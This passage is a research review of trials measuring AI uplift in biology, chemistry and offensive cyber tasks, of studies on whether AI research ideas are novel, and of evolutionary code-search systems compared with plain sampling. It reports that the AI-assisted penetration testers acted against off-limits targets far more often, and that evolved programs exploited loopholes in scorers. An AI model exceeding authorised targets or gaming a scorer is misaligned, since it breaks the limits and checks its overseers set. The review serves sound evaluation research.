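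Participants' conversations with the models suggest that the help came from usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells. For assembling DNA, the models often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, so people with models made their first requests for supplies sooner but got them right no more often. Participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells than those who used them less. Both arms rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show the necessary hand movements.

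The trial tested models that are now old. It began in June 2025 with Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5, o3 and others, and participants got access to GPT-5 only two weeks before the end. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their figures as a worst case for frontier models. They supplied the laboratory and materials, so the trial did not measure whether novices could have set up the work themselves.

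### Biology tasks on a computer

AI helps novices more with computer-based tasks than with hands-on work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices using models with novices who had only internet access, on sets of biology questions and coding tasks. Accuracy was about 5% without models and over 17% with them. There were 57 participants, according to a table of earlier studies in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), and the models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, the same generation that Hong and colleagues used.

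The study describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. That figure appears to be an odds ratio, where the odds are correct answers divided by wrong ones. Accuracy itself was about 3.4 times as high, a difference of about 12 percentage points.

The benefit also depended on the task. In one coding exercise, the average score was 0.778 with models and 0.167 without. In a long-form virology exercise, people with models scored 0.534 and people without scored 0.582, which the researchers regard as statistically similar. An average over several tasks can therefore depend as much on which tasks the researchers chose as on the model.

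A pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory put five people in each arm. The results favoured the arm with AI, but the trial was too small to be conclusive. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), the report on the pilot, argues that such studies can't rely on traditional statistical significance and should combine numbers with observation. Observation can reveal where beginners get stuck, but with five people in an arm, it is still hard to tell whether the model helped or the AI arm happened to get more able participants.

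### Developers' trials with trained scientists

In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) listed such a trial for only one of seven leading developers, Anthropic. In that trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* reports the uplift as 2.53-fold for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70-fold for Claude Sonnet 4.

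Anthropic has since tested people with more training. For Claude Mythos Preview, it asked biologists with doctorates, but no background in weapons or defence, to write a complete protocol for making a known virus. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure.

| Who wrote the protocol | Number | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
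| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview working alone | 5 | 4.0 |

The group with Mythos Preview did significantly better than the control group, six biologists who had only the internet. Nobody produced a complete protocol. In its account of the trial, Anthropic gives the size of each group but does not say how it assigned people to them, so the groups may have differed from the start.

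Biologists with Opus 4.6 made more critical failures than those with the older Opus 4.5. The newer model may have been less helpful, but the groups were small, and the Opus 4.5 group had four days to complete its 16 hours of work, while the Opus 4.6 group had three. The model working alone did about as well as biologists using it. If a larger trial found the same, it would suggest that the biologists added little to this task, although the model had extra tools when it worked alone.

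In June 2026, Anthropic reported a chemistry trial of a later model, Claude Mythos 5. Seven chemists with doctorates used the model and three used only the internet to plan a novel chemical threat. Anthropic describes the uplift as significant, but the control group was so small that one unusually good or bad chemist could change the result. Participants and expert testers found that the model had difficulty going beyond the published literature unless they prompted it in specialised ways.

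The same system card describes an exercise that comes closer to original research. Six biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a way to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three teams had a specialist in plant disease and three had a general microbiologist. Two of the three generalist teams beat all the specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

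Every team had the model, so the exercise measured how much specialist knowledge still matters when everyone has AI help. The graders guessed the time saved rather than measuring it by comparison. Anthropic repeated the exercise in September 2026 with five teams and Claude Mythos 5.1. The specialists scored slightly higher, but graders couldn't reliably tell specialist and generalist teams apart, and a generalist team received the highest mark for innovation. Seven of nine participants said they could not have completed the task without the model. Such opinions are a poor substitute for a control group. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, people without models became more convinced over time that a model would have helped them, while people who had models became less convinced.

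### Trials in cyber security

RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a randomised trial that RAND ran for the UK government's AI Security Institute between September 2025 and January 2026. The 157 participants, half of whom had AI tools, attempted challenges in network operations, attacks on operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws. The trial was meant to represent non-expert attackers.

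RAND found no statistically significant uplift. Participants struggled even with AI, and almost none solved the harder challenges. The follow-up, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), concluded that AI agents available in April 2026 make offensive cyber capabilities far more widely accessible than the language models of 2025 did. It compared the agents' performance with people's, so its result concerns what a system can do by itself. A novice could benefit from that ability just by starting an agent, without gaining any skill, and a trial of chat-based assistance would miss this kind of help.

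A newer trial did find a large effect. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recruited 40 people for a penetration test, an authorised attack on a network to find its weaknesses. They matched participants into 20 pairs, mainly by experience, and randomly chose which member of each pair would have AI. Pairing makes good use of a small sample because it gives each person's result a close comparison. The AI group used the coding agent Claude Code, running on the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Everyone had eight hours and a separate copy of the same network.

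| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of valid findings | 15.3 | 5.6 |
| Average score, weighted by severity | 65.95 | 26.75 |
| Participants with a finding inside the internal network | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Participants who acted outside the authorised targets | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

In 18 of the 20 pairs, the person with AI had both more findings and the higher score, though the best individual score, 158, came from someone without AI. The last row shows a problem that success rates would not measure. The AI arm took 505 actions against off-limits targets, compared with eight in the other arm.

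Yu and colleagues also ran the agent alone once. It made 22 findings and scored 76, above the average for people working with it, but it never got into the internal network. They suggest that people and models together reach places that neither reaches easily alone. The comparison with people working alone supports this, but the agent's single run is much weaker evidence. Seven of the 20 people with AI also failed to get inside, so an equally good agent would fail a single attempt about a third of the time.

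The difference in results between the RAND trial and this one may not be due only to a year of progress in AI, because the participants and tasks also differed. RAND studied lower-skilled people on set challenges, whereas Yu and colleagues matched people by their experience of penetration testing and let them choose what to attack.

### Why a known target hides new ideas

In most of these trials, the researchers knew the right answer before anyone began. Hong and colleagues gave participants the DNA sequences they had to assemble and checked the results against them. A participant who followed a textbook method and one who invented a better method would both have passed. The trial could record whether a model helped participants finish sooner, but the pass mark would not show whether anyone had invented a better method.

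A graded protocol is even more restrictive. When the procedure is already published, graders award points for the steps they expect and may mark down a sound step they have never seen. Multiple-choice questions don't allow new answers. These trials can show that people reach known methods faster or more reliably with a model than with a search engine, but they give no direct evidence about whether the model can supply an idea nobody has recorded.

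Hong and colleagues kept laboratory notebooks and chat logs, which might still contain a new route to a known goal. But novices would seldom recognise an unusual suggestion as promising, and they might abandon a good one at the first failed experiment. Anthropic observed that when Mythos 5 did go beyond the literature, people needed their own expertise to separate promising ideas from speculation.

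The penetration test is a partial exception, because Yu and colleagues did not limit participants to a fixed list of answers. They compiled the list afterwards, checking each reported finding and removing duplicates. Together, participants with AI made 104 distinct findings and those without made 62. The AI arm made 58 findings that the control arm missed, and the control arm made 16 that the AI arm missed, including 11 of the two most serious grades. The researchers graded findings by severity, not by whether the technique was already known, so some or all of the 58 may have come from standard methods applied more widely. Participants who used the same AI setup also tended to follow similar attack paths, which may help explain why the AI arm missed the 16.

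No comparable randomised trial of AI help in research mathematics appears to have been published. Such a trial would be difficult to run because only a few people may know enough to attempt a given open problem, whereas a hundred novices can all try to grow the same cells. Once one person publishes a proof, the problem is also no longer open for the others. Researchers could instead use unpublished lemmas, which are smaller and easier to keep secret, but they would learn less about the kind of idea that settles a famous conjecture.

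### A design that could separate search from new ideas

A trial could address novelty more directly by varying both the tools and the kind of task. One arm would have no tools, one would have a search engine, one would have a model with no access to outside documents, and one would have a full model that can search. Each arm would attempt some tasks with a published route to the answer and some without. The tasks without a published route would need answers that the organisers had kept private or that anyone could check by measurement or proof.

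| Comparison | Published route | No published route |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine against no tools | The value of looking up the answer | The value of looking up useful parts |
| Offline model against no tools | Help from what the model remembers and works out | Help that can't come from remembering the full answer |
| Full model against offline model | The value of letting the model search | How far the model depends on finding useful parts |
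| Full model against search engine | The uplift that most biology trials measure | Help beyond what a person could get by searching |

The last row would be the most informative. Suppose, with invented numbers, that chemists solve 50% of the published tasks with a search engine and 80% with the full model, but 5% and 8% of the unpublished tasks. The gain falls from 30 points to 3, which suggests the model is mainly a better way to find known answers. If they instead solved 35% of the unpublished tasks with the full model, the gain would be 30 points on both sets of tasks, and access to existing answers could not explain it.

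The researchers would have to choose their measure in advance. In the first version of the example, the full model multiplies success by 1.6 on both kinds of task, so by ratio it helps equally with each. Subtraction seems better if the question is how many more problems people solve. But the baseline is hard to estimate when hardly anyone succeeds without AI.

Even a large gain on the unpublished tasks would not prove that the model had new ideas, because it could have run through standard methods faster than a person can, like the chemist's robot that tests 4,000 catalogued additives. To check this, the organisers could add an arm with conventional search software and the same computing budget. They could also ask experts to classify each successful method without knowing which arm it came from.

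The participants would have to be experts, since novices would probably fail nearly every unpublished task whatever tools they had. However, some experts will already know how to solve the published tasks and will succeed without any tools. Experts also vary in ways that are hard to match. One remedy is to have each expert attempt several tasks, with a different set of tools each time and in a random order. This reduces the number of people needed, but an expert may learn a trick from the model and use it in a later task where the model isn't available.

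Such trials would still have to be large. If the success rate is 5% in one arm and 15% in the other, a trial needs about 140 people in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Comparing two gains takes many more. Suppose the full model raises success from 50% to 70% on published tasks and from 5% to 15% on unpublished ones. Showing that the first gain is larger would take about 500 independent attempts for each combination of arm and task type, or 2,000 in total. At the 16 hours per task that Anthropic allowed its biologists, this comes to 32,000 hours of expert work, compared with the roughly 23,000 hours that novices spent in the laboratory in the trial by Hong and colleagues.

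A smaller trial could drop the arm with no tools and the offline model, leaving those four combinations and the full 2,000 attempts. It would show whether the model helps where no published answer exists, but not how much of that help depends on the model's ability to search. The organisers could reduce the number of attempts further by scoring partial progress instead of only success or failure. But for unpublished problems, they would first have to agree on what counts as progress, and a scale based on the approach they know could give a better one a lower score.

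## Experiments on whether AI research ideas are new

A trial with a known right answer leaves little room for a new idea. Some researchers have therefore asked experts to judge the novelty of research proposals, some written by people and some by AI. The results depend heavily on what the experts know and on whether they are told to look for earlier work.

### A blind comparison with experts' ideas

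Most later work responds to one experiment. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) paid 49 researchers in language processing to write one proposal each about prompting, which means getting better results from a language model by changing its instructions. An AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet also wrote a proposal on each researcher's chosen topic. The system retrieved relevant papers, generated 4,000 short ideas per topic, discarded near-duplicates and ranked the rest by comparing them in pairs. Si also picked a third set of 49 proposals by hand from the system's output.

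A language model rewrote all the proposals in one style. In a small test, experts identified the AI proposals no better than chance. Then 79 reviewers, who did not know where each proposal came from, wrote 298 reviews with scores from 1 to 10.

| Average score | Human | AI | AI, chosen by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
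| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

Both AI sets scored significantly higher for novelty than the human set, and the result held when the researchers averaged the scores by proposal or compared them within each reviewer. The differences in feasibility were small enough to be due to chance.

The human ideas were probably not the writers' best. Of the 49 writers, 37 thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they ranked it in about the top 43% of their past ideas. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026), a survey of evaluation methods, points out that each person supplied a single idea, while the AI system sampled many and filtered them extensively. The experiment therefore compared the best of many AI ideas with ordinary human ideas written to a deadline.

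Reviewers also often disagreed. Si and colleagues split the reviewers into two halves and checked whether the halves agreed on the best and worst quarters of the proposals. They agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. *Navigating Ideation Space* (2026) calculated that reviewers gave the same idea the same novelty score only 19.6% of the time, and scores within one point of each other 49.1% of the time. Random disagreement makes individual scores unreliable but would not favour one group of proposals over another, whereas a bias shared by most reviewers could.

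Scoring proposals one at a time also hides repetition. Only about 200 of the 4,000 short ideas on each topic were distinct, but a reviewer who sees just one idea can't know that. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) instead compares the whole distribution of AI ideas with the ideas in human-written papers.

### What happened when researchers carried the ideas out

Si, Hashimoto and Yang followed up in *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025) by randomly assigning the earlier proposals to 43 researchers, who carried out 19 human ideas and 24 AI ideas. Each researcher spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. They could change details such as the choice of dataset, but not the proposed method. Then 58 reviewers scored the finished projects, again without knowing whether each idea came from a human or an AI.

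The average novelty score of the AI ideas fell from 5.78 to 4.73, while that of the human ideas barely changed, from 4.91 to 4.90. The drop was significantly larger for the AI ideas (p = 0.025). Afterwards the human ideas scored slightly higher, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.59).

Testing an idea does not make it less original. A few competing papers may have appeared in the meantime, but they could have affected both groups. The novelty scores more likely fell because the reviewers had more to judge. Reviewers of the original proposals had often assumed that a method would work. Reviewers of the finished projects could see weak results, missing comparisons with earlier methods and high computing costs. A poor impression of a project may have lowered its novelty score too. In the 2024 experiment, novelty and excitement scores correlated at 0.72. The follow-up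 is good evidence that the first ratings were fragile, but it does not show that any of the AI ideas already existed.

### What happened when experts looked for sources

Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, tested whether AI-written research documents copied earlier work. They gave 13 experts a total of 50 documents: 36 new proposals made with the code from the 2024 experiment, four example proposals from that experiment, and ten papers by a system called The AI Scientist. The experts had to assume each document was copied and search for the original. They scored each document from 1, for a completely new method, to 5, for a method that matched one or two earlier papers step by step. Gupta and Pruthi then wrote to the suspected sources' authors and adjusted the scores according to their replies.

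Those authors confirmed a score of 4 or 5 for 12 of the 50 documents, or 24%. Including cases where the authors could not be reached, the total is 18, or 36%. Seven of the 12 confirmed cases scored 5. The other five scored 4, meaning that much of the method combined two or three earlier papers. Some of these combinations may not have been recorded before, so the share of documents that merely repeated a known method could be closer to 14% than 24%.

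One of the step-by-step matches was "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", an example proposal from the 2024 experiment. It suggests asking a model the same question several times, comparing every pair of answers, drawing a "resonance graph" of how well they support each other, and using the graph to estimate how far to trust the model. Lin, Trivedi and Sun had published this method in 2023, using the plainer term "weighted adjacency matrix" for the graph. The experiment's reviewers did not notice the overlap and gave the proposal an average overall score of 6.

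Gupta and Pruthi call such cases plagiarism, though some of them may be independent rediscoveries.

The 24% figure could be too high or too low. It could be too high because the experts were told in their instructions that the researchers expected to find copying. Each expert who judged new proposals also chose three from a set of five, and may have picked the most suspicious. In four cases, the supposed source's own authors lowered the score by two points or more. Their check removed some false matches, although authors may also be quick to see their own work in someone else's. The figure could be too low because the experts had limited time and probably missed some sources.

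### Why an unfamiliar idea looks new

A reviewer who relies on memory can judge only whether a proposal resembles something she knows, so an old idea will look new to her if she hasn't read the earlier paper. Hiding the author's identity protects against prejudice for or against AI, but not against this mistake. In the 2024 experiment, 80 of the 298 reviews linked to earlier papers, so some reviewers did more than report whether an idea felt familiar. But a typical review took half an hour, which is little time for a thorough search.

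Let *q* be the share of proposals that already exist in the literature, and *m* the chance that a reviewer misses the earlier work. If reviewers recognise every new idea as new, then

share judged new = (1 − q) + q × m.

The true share of new proposals is 1 − q, so blind ratings overstate novelty whenever reviewers miss a source. This error favours AI only if reviewers also miss more of the sources behind AI proposals than behind human ones. In an invented example, 30 of every 100 proposals in each group are old, and reviewers miss 40% of the sources behind the human proposals and 80% of those behind the AI ones. They would judge 82 human proposals and 94 AI proposals to be new, although only 70 in each group are.

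Sources may be harder to spot in AI proposals. Reviewers in the 2024 experiment described the human ideas as more grounded in existing research, and often named the technique that a proposal extended. AI proposals also tend to use different words from human papers. Gupta and Pruthi found that a simple classifier could tell AI proposals from published human papers 94.2% of the time using only the words in their titles.

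In *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (2026), experts often described AI-written research questions as small changes to the paper the model had started from. But the questions written by human authors were closer to those papers on an automated measure of similarity in meaning. A proposal can therefore seem further from existing work than its idea is.

None of these experiments measured *m* separately for human and AI proposals. Missed sources clearly explain the favourable reviews of "Semantic Resonance", but it is unknown how much of the overall gap in novelty scores they explain.

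### Would human proposals fail the same search?

Most human proposals might also look derivative to an expert determined to find a source. Gupta and Pruthi can't rule this out, because they gave their experts no human proposals to check.

Reviews of human papers partly support the reply, because human researchers evidently repeat earlier work too and their peers often tolerate it. In *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected about 8,300 reviews from a leading machine-learning conference in 2022 and 2023 in which the reviewer named earlier work that had already established one of the paper's contributions. In a sample of 160 of these papers, the conference had accepted 62.

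But disputing one contribution is a much weaker criticism than matching the whole method step by step. We also can't tell from the reviews how many human papers would be matched to earlier work in a search like Gupta and Pruthi's. The reply is a good objection to the claim that AI proposals are less original than human ones, but it doesn't show that the matched AI proposals are new.

In a direct test, the same experts would review a mix of human and AI proposals without knowing which were which, and search equally hard for earlier work that closely matches each one. If 24% of AI proposals and 10% of human proposals truly had close matches, the test would need about 110 proposals from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

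### Teams with and without AI

Many proposals now come from people and AI working together. *Beyond Better Ideas* (Chen, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) studied 35 student teams, some that worked with AI and some with only people. Each team wrote a one-page proposal and revised it a week later, which produced 36 proposals from human-AI teams and 34 from all-human teams, on 20 research questions.

On a five-point scale, human reviewers rated the human-AI proposals 0.04 points higher for overall quality and 0.19 points higher for novelty. The 95% confidence interval for novelty runs from −0.19 to +0.58, so the experiment does not rule out a small loss or a substantial gain. Both kinds of team worked on the same question in only one of the 20 cases, so a difference between them could also come from the questions. Revision had a clearer benefit, raising overall quality by 0.18 points across all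 teams.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether a classifier could tell proposals by all-human teams from those by human-AI teams. For training data, they had GPT-4.1 write two methods for each of 1,000 published papers, one using information from the paper and one using only the research question. They used these as stand-ins for all-human and human-AI work, respectively, and trained the model Qwen3-14B to tell them apart. On the students' proposals, its accuracy was 65.7% or 67.1%, depending on which of two versions of the text it received. Always guessing "human-AI" would have been right 51.4% of the time.

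Each team contributed two drafts, which makes the improvement look more certain than it is. If the classifier usually gave both drafts the same label, 65.7% amounts to about 23 of 35 teams classified correctly, which is not clearly better than always guessing the larger group. Some of the signal may also come from the different research questions. Even a perfect classifier would identify only the kind of team. It would not show who supplied the main idea or whether anyone had published it before.

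### How well automated scores agree with experts

Chen and colleagues had GPT-4.1 score the same proposals. Averaged over all six ratings, it scored the human-AI proposals 0.13 points higher than the all-human ones, while the human reviewers' averages for the two groups were equal. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) reports a similar preference. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave AI hypotheses an average novelty score of 6.67 and the human authors' own hypotheses 4.36, but the study's evidence from experts did not support this preference.

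A model can also give sensible reasons for a wrong verdict. *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026) tested models on 1,381 research ideas that experts had judged. The models' explanations closely resembled the experts', but their novelty scores often differed. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* found that small changes to the wording of the instructions could change a model's accuracy considerably, and that the effect was larger when some of the ideas were written by AI.

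Newer models are better at judging research ideas. *InsightPro* (2026) had three experts score 72 AI ideas on novelty and five other qualities. Averaged over the six qualities, the experts' scores correlated at 0.57 with each other, and GPT-6 Astra's scores correlated at 0.59 with the experts'.

A judge could agree with an expert more closely than the experts agree with each other. If each expert's score combines a shared judgement with independent noise, a judge that captured the shared part perfectly would have a correlation of about √0.57, or 0.75, with any one expert. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) also used a small sample, testing a novelty judge on 98 ideas. It found almost no difference from the human level of agreement, but the 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.30 to +0.25.

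Expert ratings are a flawed target if experts mistake unfamiliar ideas for new ones, because a model that matches the ratings perfectly will make the same mistake. *HindSight* (Jiang, 2026) instead checked whether AI ideas matched papers published over the following 30 months, and weighted the matches by citations and place of publication. Ideas that a language model had rated as more novel tended to score lower (correlation −0.29). Jiang concludes that models overvalue ideas that merely sound new. However, the most original ideas may take longer than 30 months to appear in a paper.

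Liu and colleagues tested automated novelty checks on proposals whose novelty they could control. They had a model disguise 95 recent papers as 380 new-looking proposals, then tested whether the checks would reject each proposal when the original paper was in a small collection of earlier work. They also removed the original to see whether the checks would accept the same proposal. Finally, they tested the checks on 400 AI ideas that a labelling model had classified as having no precedent in the collection but appearing in later papers.

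| Novelty check | Disguised papers rejected, of 380 | Rejected with the original removed | Ideas rejected that appeared in later papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter from Si and colleagues | 380 | 359 | 96.0% |
| The AI Scientist, version 1 | 380 | 91 | 51.8% |
| CoI-Agent | 368 | 31 | 3.8% |
| ClaimNov | 367 | 18 | 1.5% |

Liu and colleagues built ClaimNov, a filter that divides a proposal into separate claims and rates how fully earlier papers cover each one. A language model then uses these ratings to judge the whole proposal. When they changed the rule to reject any proposal with a central claim already in print, the filter caught all 380 copies but also rejected 56.8% of the ideas that appeared in later papers.

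These collections held only 20 papers for each disguised proposal, so ClaimNov did not have to find the original among millions. Gupta and Pruthi's experiments suggest that finding the original is harder than recognising the copying once it is found. They asked GPT-4o to disguise 480 papers as new proposals, then tested whether models could detect the copying. Given the original paper, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each recognised about 89% of the copies. When the models had to find the original through an academic search engine, the rates fell to 68.5% and 51.3%. Gupta and Pruthi also ran 36 of the copies through Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism detector, which detected none of them.

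## Comparing discovery systems with plain sampling at equal cost

Judging a research proposal takes experts, who often disagree. For some problems, a computer can score the answers instead, so a system can try thousands without anyone reading them. Google DeepMind built two well-known systems of this kind, FunSearch and its successor, AlphaEvolve. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) introduced FunSearch in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, and Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) describe AlphaEvolve in *AlphaEvolve*. FunSearch produced the bin-packing rule that Duede and Friedman discuss.

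### How an evolutionary system works

Suppose the problem is to pack 26 circles into a square with sides of length 1, making the sum of their radii as large as possible. A person gives AlphaEvolve a crude starting program and a scorer. The scorer is a short piece of code that rejects packings in which circles overlap or stick out of the square, and otherwise returns the sum of the radii. The person can also add advice or relevant papers. The system then repeats these steps:

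1. It picks an earlier program to improve, favouring high scores, and a few others as inspiration.
2. It puts these programs and their scores into a prompt for a language model.
3. The model proposes changes to the code, which give a new program.
4. The scorer runs the new program and gives it a number.
5. The new program joins the collection, and if it scores well it may seed later rounds.

FunSearch applies this loop to one short function and needs about a million samples from its model, whereas AlphaEvolve can change whole files and needs only thousands. Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%.

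The number of model calls can greatly understate the amount of searching. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tested AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. They usually had it write programs that search for an answer within a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, so one model call can start a search through millions of candidates.

When a discovery system beats a record, the success may come from the number of attempts, the search procedure, the model's proposals, or the person who wrote the scorer and the advice. Researchers can apply the counterfactual test to the software by removing one part at a time, which is called ablation. To test the whole search procedure, they can replace it with plain sampling, in which they ask the same model for a program many times, starting afresh each time, and keep the best one. The comparison is fair only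 if both methods have the same budget.

### What many attempts can do

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each independent attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that all *n* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand tries on average (*p* = 0.001), its chance of at least one success is 9.5% after 100 attempts, 63% after 1,000 and 99.3% after 5,000, even though it is no better at the problem on the last attempt than on the first. Results on open problems are therefore comparable only if the tests use a fixed budget.

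FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, larger than any known before. A cap set is a collection of points in a grid with three positions along each dimension, with no three on a line. Only four of 140 runs found one of that size, so a single run has about a 3% chance of success, and it would take 104 runs to have a 95% chance of at least one success. Four successes are too few for a precise estimate, so the number of runs needed could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 to 400.

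The formula also shows why the budget matters. Suppose a proposal from an evolutionary system succeeds 0.2% of the time, twice as often as a fresh sample, but costs six times as much. With 1,000 attempts each, evolution succeeds 86% of the time and sampling 63%. With equal spending, sampling gets 6,000 attempts and succeeds 99.8% of the time. (Real evolutionary proposals build on each other, so their success rate can change during a run.)

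Repetition helps only if *p* is above zero and the scorer can detect success. If the scorer has a loophole, the same formula gives the chance that at least one attempt will exploit it.

### Two simple baselines

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, compared evolutionary systems with two much simpler methods, plain sampling and sequential conditioned sampling. The second method generates a batch of programs, then shows the model a few that ran successfully and asks for another batch. It picks these examples at random, regardless of their scores.

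The researchers gave the discovery systems and plain sampling equal amounts of whichever resource usually limits each kind of task. AlphaEvolve's code is not public, so for the mathematical problems they used ShinkaEvolve, an open system of the same type.

| Tasks | Budget | Evolutionary system | Plain sampling equal or better | Conditioned sampling equal or better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine mathematical problems | $20 of model use per problem | ShinkaEvolve | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
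| Ten machine-learning competitions | 24 hours each | AIDE | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Ten optimisation problems | 50 programs each | ShinkaEvolve | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Designing a sequence of model calls to answer contest questions | About 50 designs for sampling, at least as many for evolution | ShinkaEvolve and ADAS | About equal to ShinkaEvolve | Not tested |

In every setting, at least one baseline matched or beat the evolutionary system. But six of nine and six of ten are close to an even split, and the researchers ran ShinkaEvolve only once on each mathematical problem because of the cost. The results are good evidence that the elaborate search procedures added little at these budgets, but weak evidence that the simple methods are better.

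The comparison may come out differently for larger efforts. One of the nine problems is to find how many equal spheres can touch a central sphere in 11 dimensions. AlphaEvolve reached 593, one more than the previous record, while both baselines reached 438 and ShinkaEvolve reached 402. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert guidance, so we can't tell how much of the gap is due to its search procedure.

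In the contest-question task, the scores were noisy, so every search method tended to pick designs that had scored well by luck. The accuracy of these designs fell by more than ten percentage points on the next year's contest, where none did as well as having the model answer each question several times and taking the most common answer. Gideoni and colleagues got a better design from plain sampling by retesting the most promising candidates before choosing one.

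### Counting tokens instead of proposals

Researchers often compare evolution with plain sampling by giving each the same number of proposals. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) show that evolution then used roughly six times as many tokens, the pieces of text a model reads and writes. Each evolutionary proposal used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens because its prompt had to include the current program and some earlier ones, while a fresh sample used 4,000 to 6,000.

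The IBM Research group replayed the logs of 600 runs covering five tasks and three evolutionary methods (OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve). All used GPT-5 mini. The table gives the range across the three methods after the group removed programs that exploited the scorers.

| Task | Evolution's lead at equal proposals | Evolution's lead at equal tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Placing points in a triangle (the Heilbronn problem) | 31 to 33% | 23 to 28% |
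| Planning data transfers between cloud servers | 2 to 6% | −1 to 5% |
| Packing circles | 2 to 4% | 1 to 4% |
| Scheduling database transactions | 3 to 4% | 2 to 4% |
| Scheduling work for language models | 0% | 0% |

At equal tokens, evolution's lead over plain sampling was 5% or less in 12 of the 15 pairs of task and method. All three larger leads were on the Heilbronn problem, where the aim is to place points so that the smallest triangle formed by any three is as large as possible. Oved and colleagues suggest that repeatedly editing a good program keeps producing gains on this problem.

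The sixfold difference in budget had a limited effect because plain sampling had nearly stopped improving on most tasks. The last doubling of the number of samples raised the score by 3.63% on the cloud task and by less than 1.5% on the others. Even with the same number of proposals, evolution led plain sampling by 5% or less in 11 of the 15 pairs.

A loophole in the transaction scheduling scorer, which accepted incomplete schedules, had a far larger effect. AdaEvolve originally scored 5.06 times as high as plain sampling, but its best program had scheduled only three of 300 transactions. When the researchers required a complete schedule, the ratio fell to 1.02.

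AlphaEvolve improved the previous circle-packing record by about 0.07%, so evolution's 4% lead on that problem is large. The comparison also ended when the fresh samples ran out, while evolution was still improving, so its lead might have grown with more tokens. The result also depends on the model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, evolution led by an average of 30% at equal tokens on the three computing tasks, and by more than 50% on the cloud task. The study supports counting tokens when comparing methods, but it doesn't show that evolution is generally useless.

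### How the budget changes the ranking

In *Evolution or Illusion?*, published a month earlier, the same group (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) asked whether a method that wins at one budget also wins at another. They gave each of the three methods up to 40 separate runs of 200 proposals. On the cloud task, EvoX came last with one run per method and first with 40.

The best way to divide a budget also varied by method. On a task of scheduling language-model work, with a budget of about 800 proposals, EvoX did best with four long runs and OpenEvolve with 36 short ones. Comparing one run of each method can therefore favour the method better suited to a single run. The forty-run ranking is also uncertain because it is based on the best result from a single set of forty runs, which one lucky run can decide.

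In *The Little Scientist*, Smith (2026), an independent researcher, tested a different search procedure, which made a model write a hypothesis, predict the result, test its code and explain any discrepancy. The system produced a program for finding recurring patterns in DNA that outperformed a standard tool. Smith then removed parts of the procedure and compared ten versions with the best of 15 fresh samples. Seven versions failed to beat the samples, and the full procedure did worse than the samples while using seven to eight times as many tokens.

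A minimal version, which was given little more than the problem and its last attempt, scored 0.89 on the practice test, against 0.85 for the fresh samples. On separate genomic data, however, its best program scored 0.874 and the best fresh sample 0.876. Feedback seems to have helped the model do well on the practice test without producing a better program for real data. The comparison covered only one task and one model, so feedback may help more on other problems.

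### The contribution of the person who sets the problem

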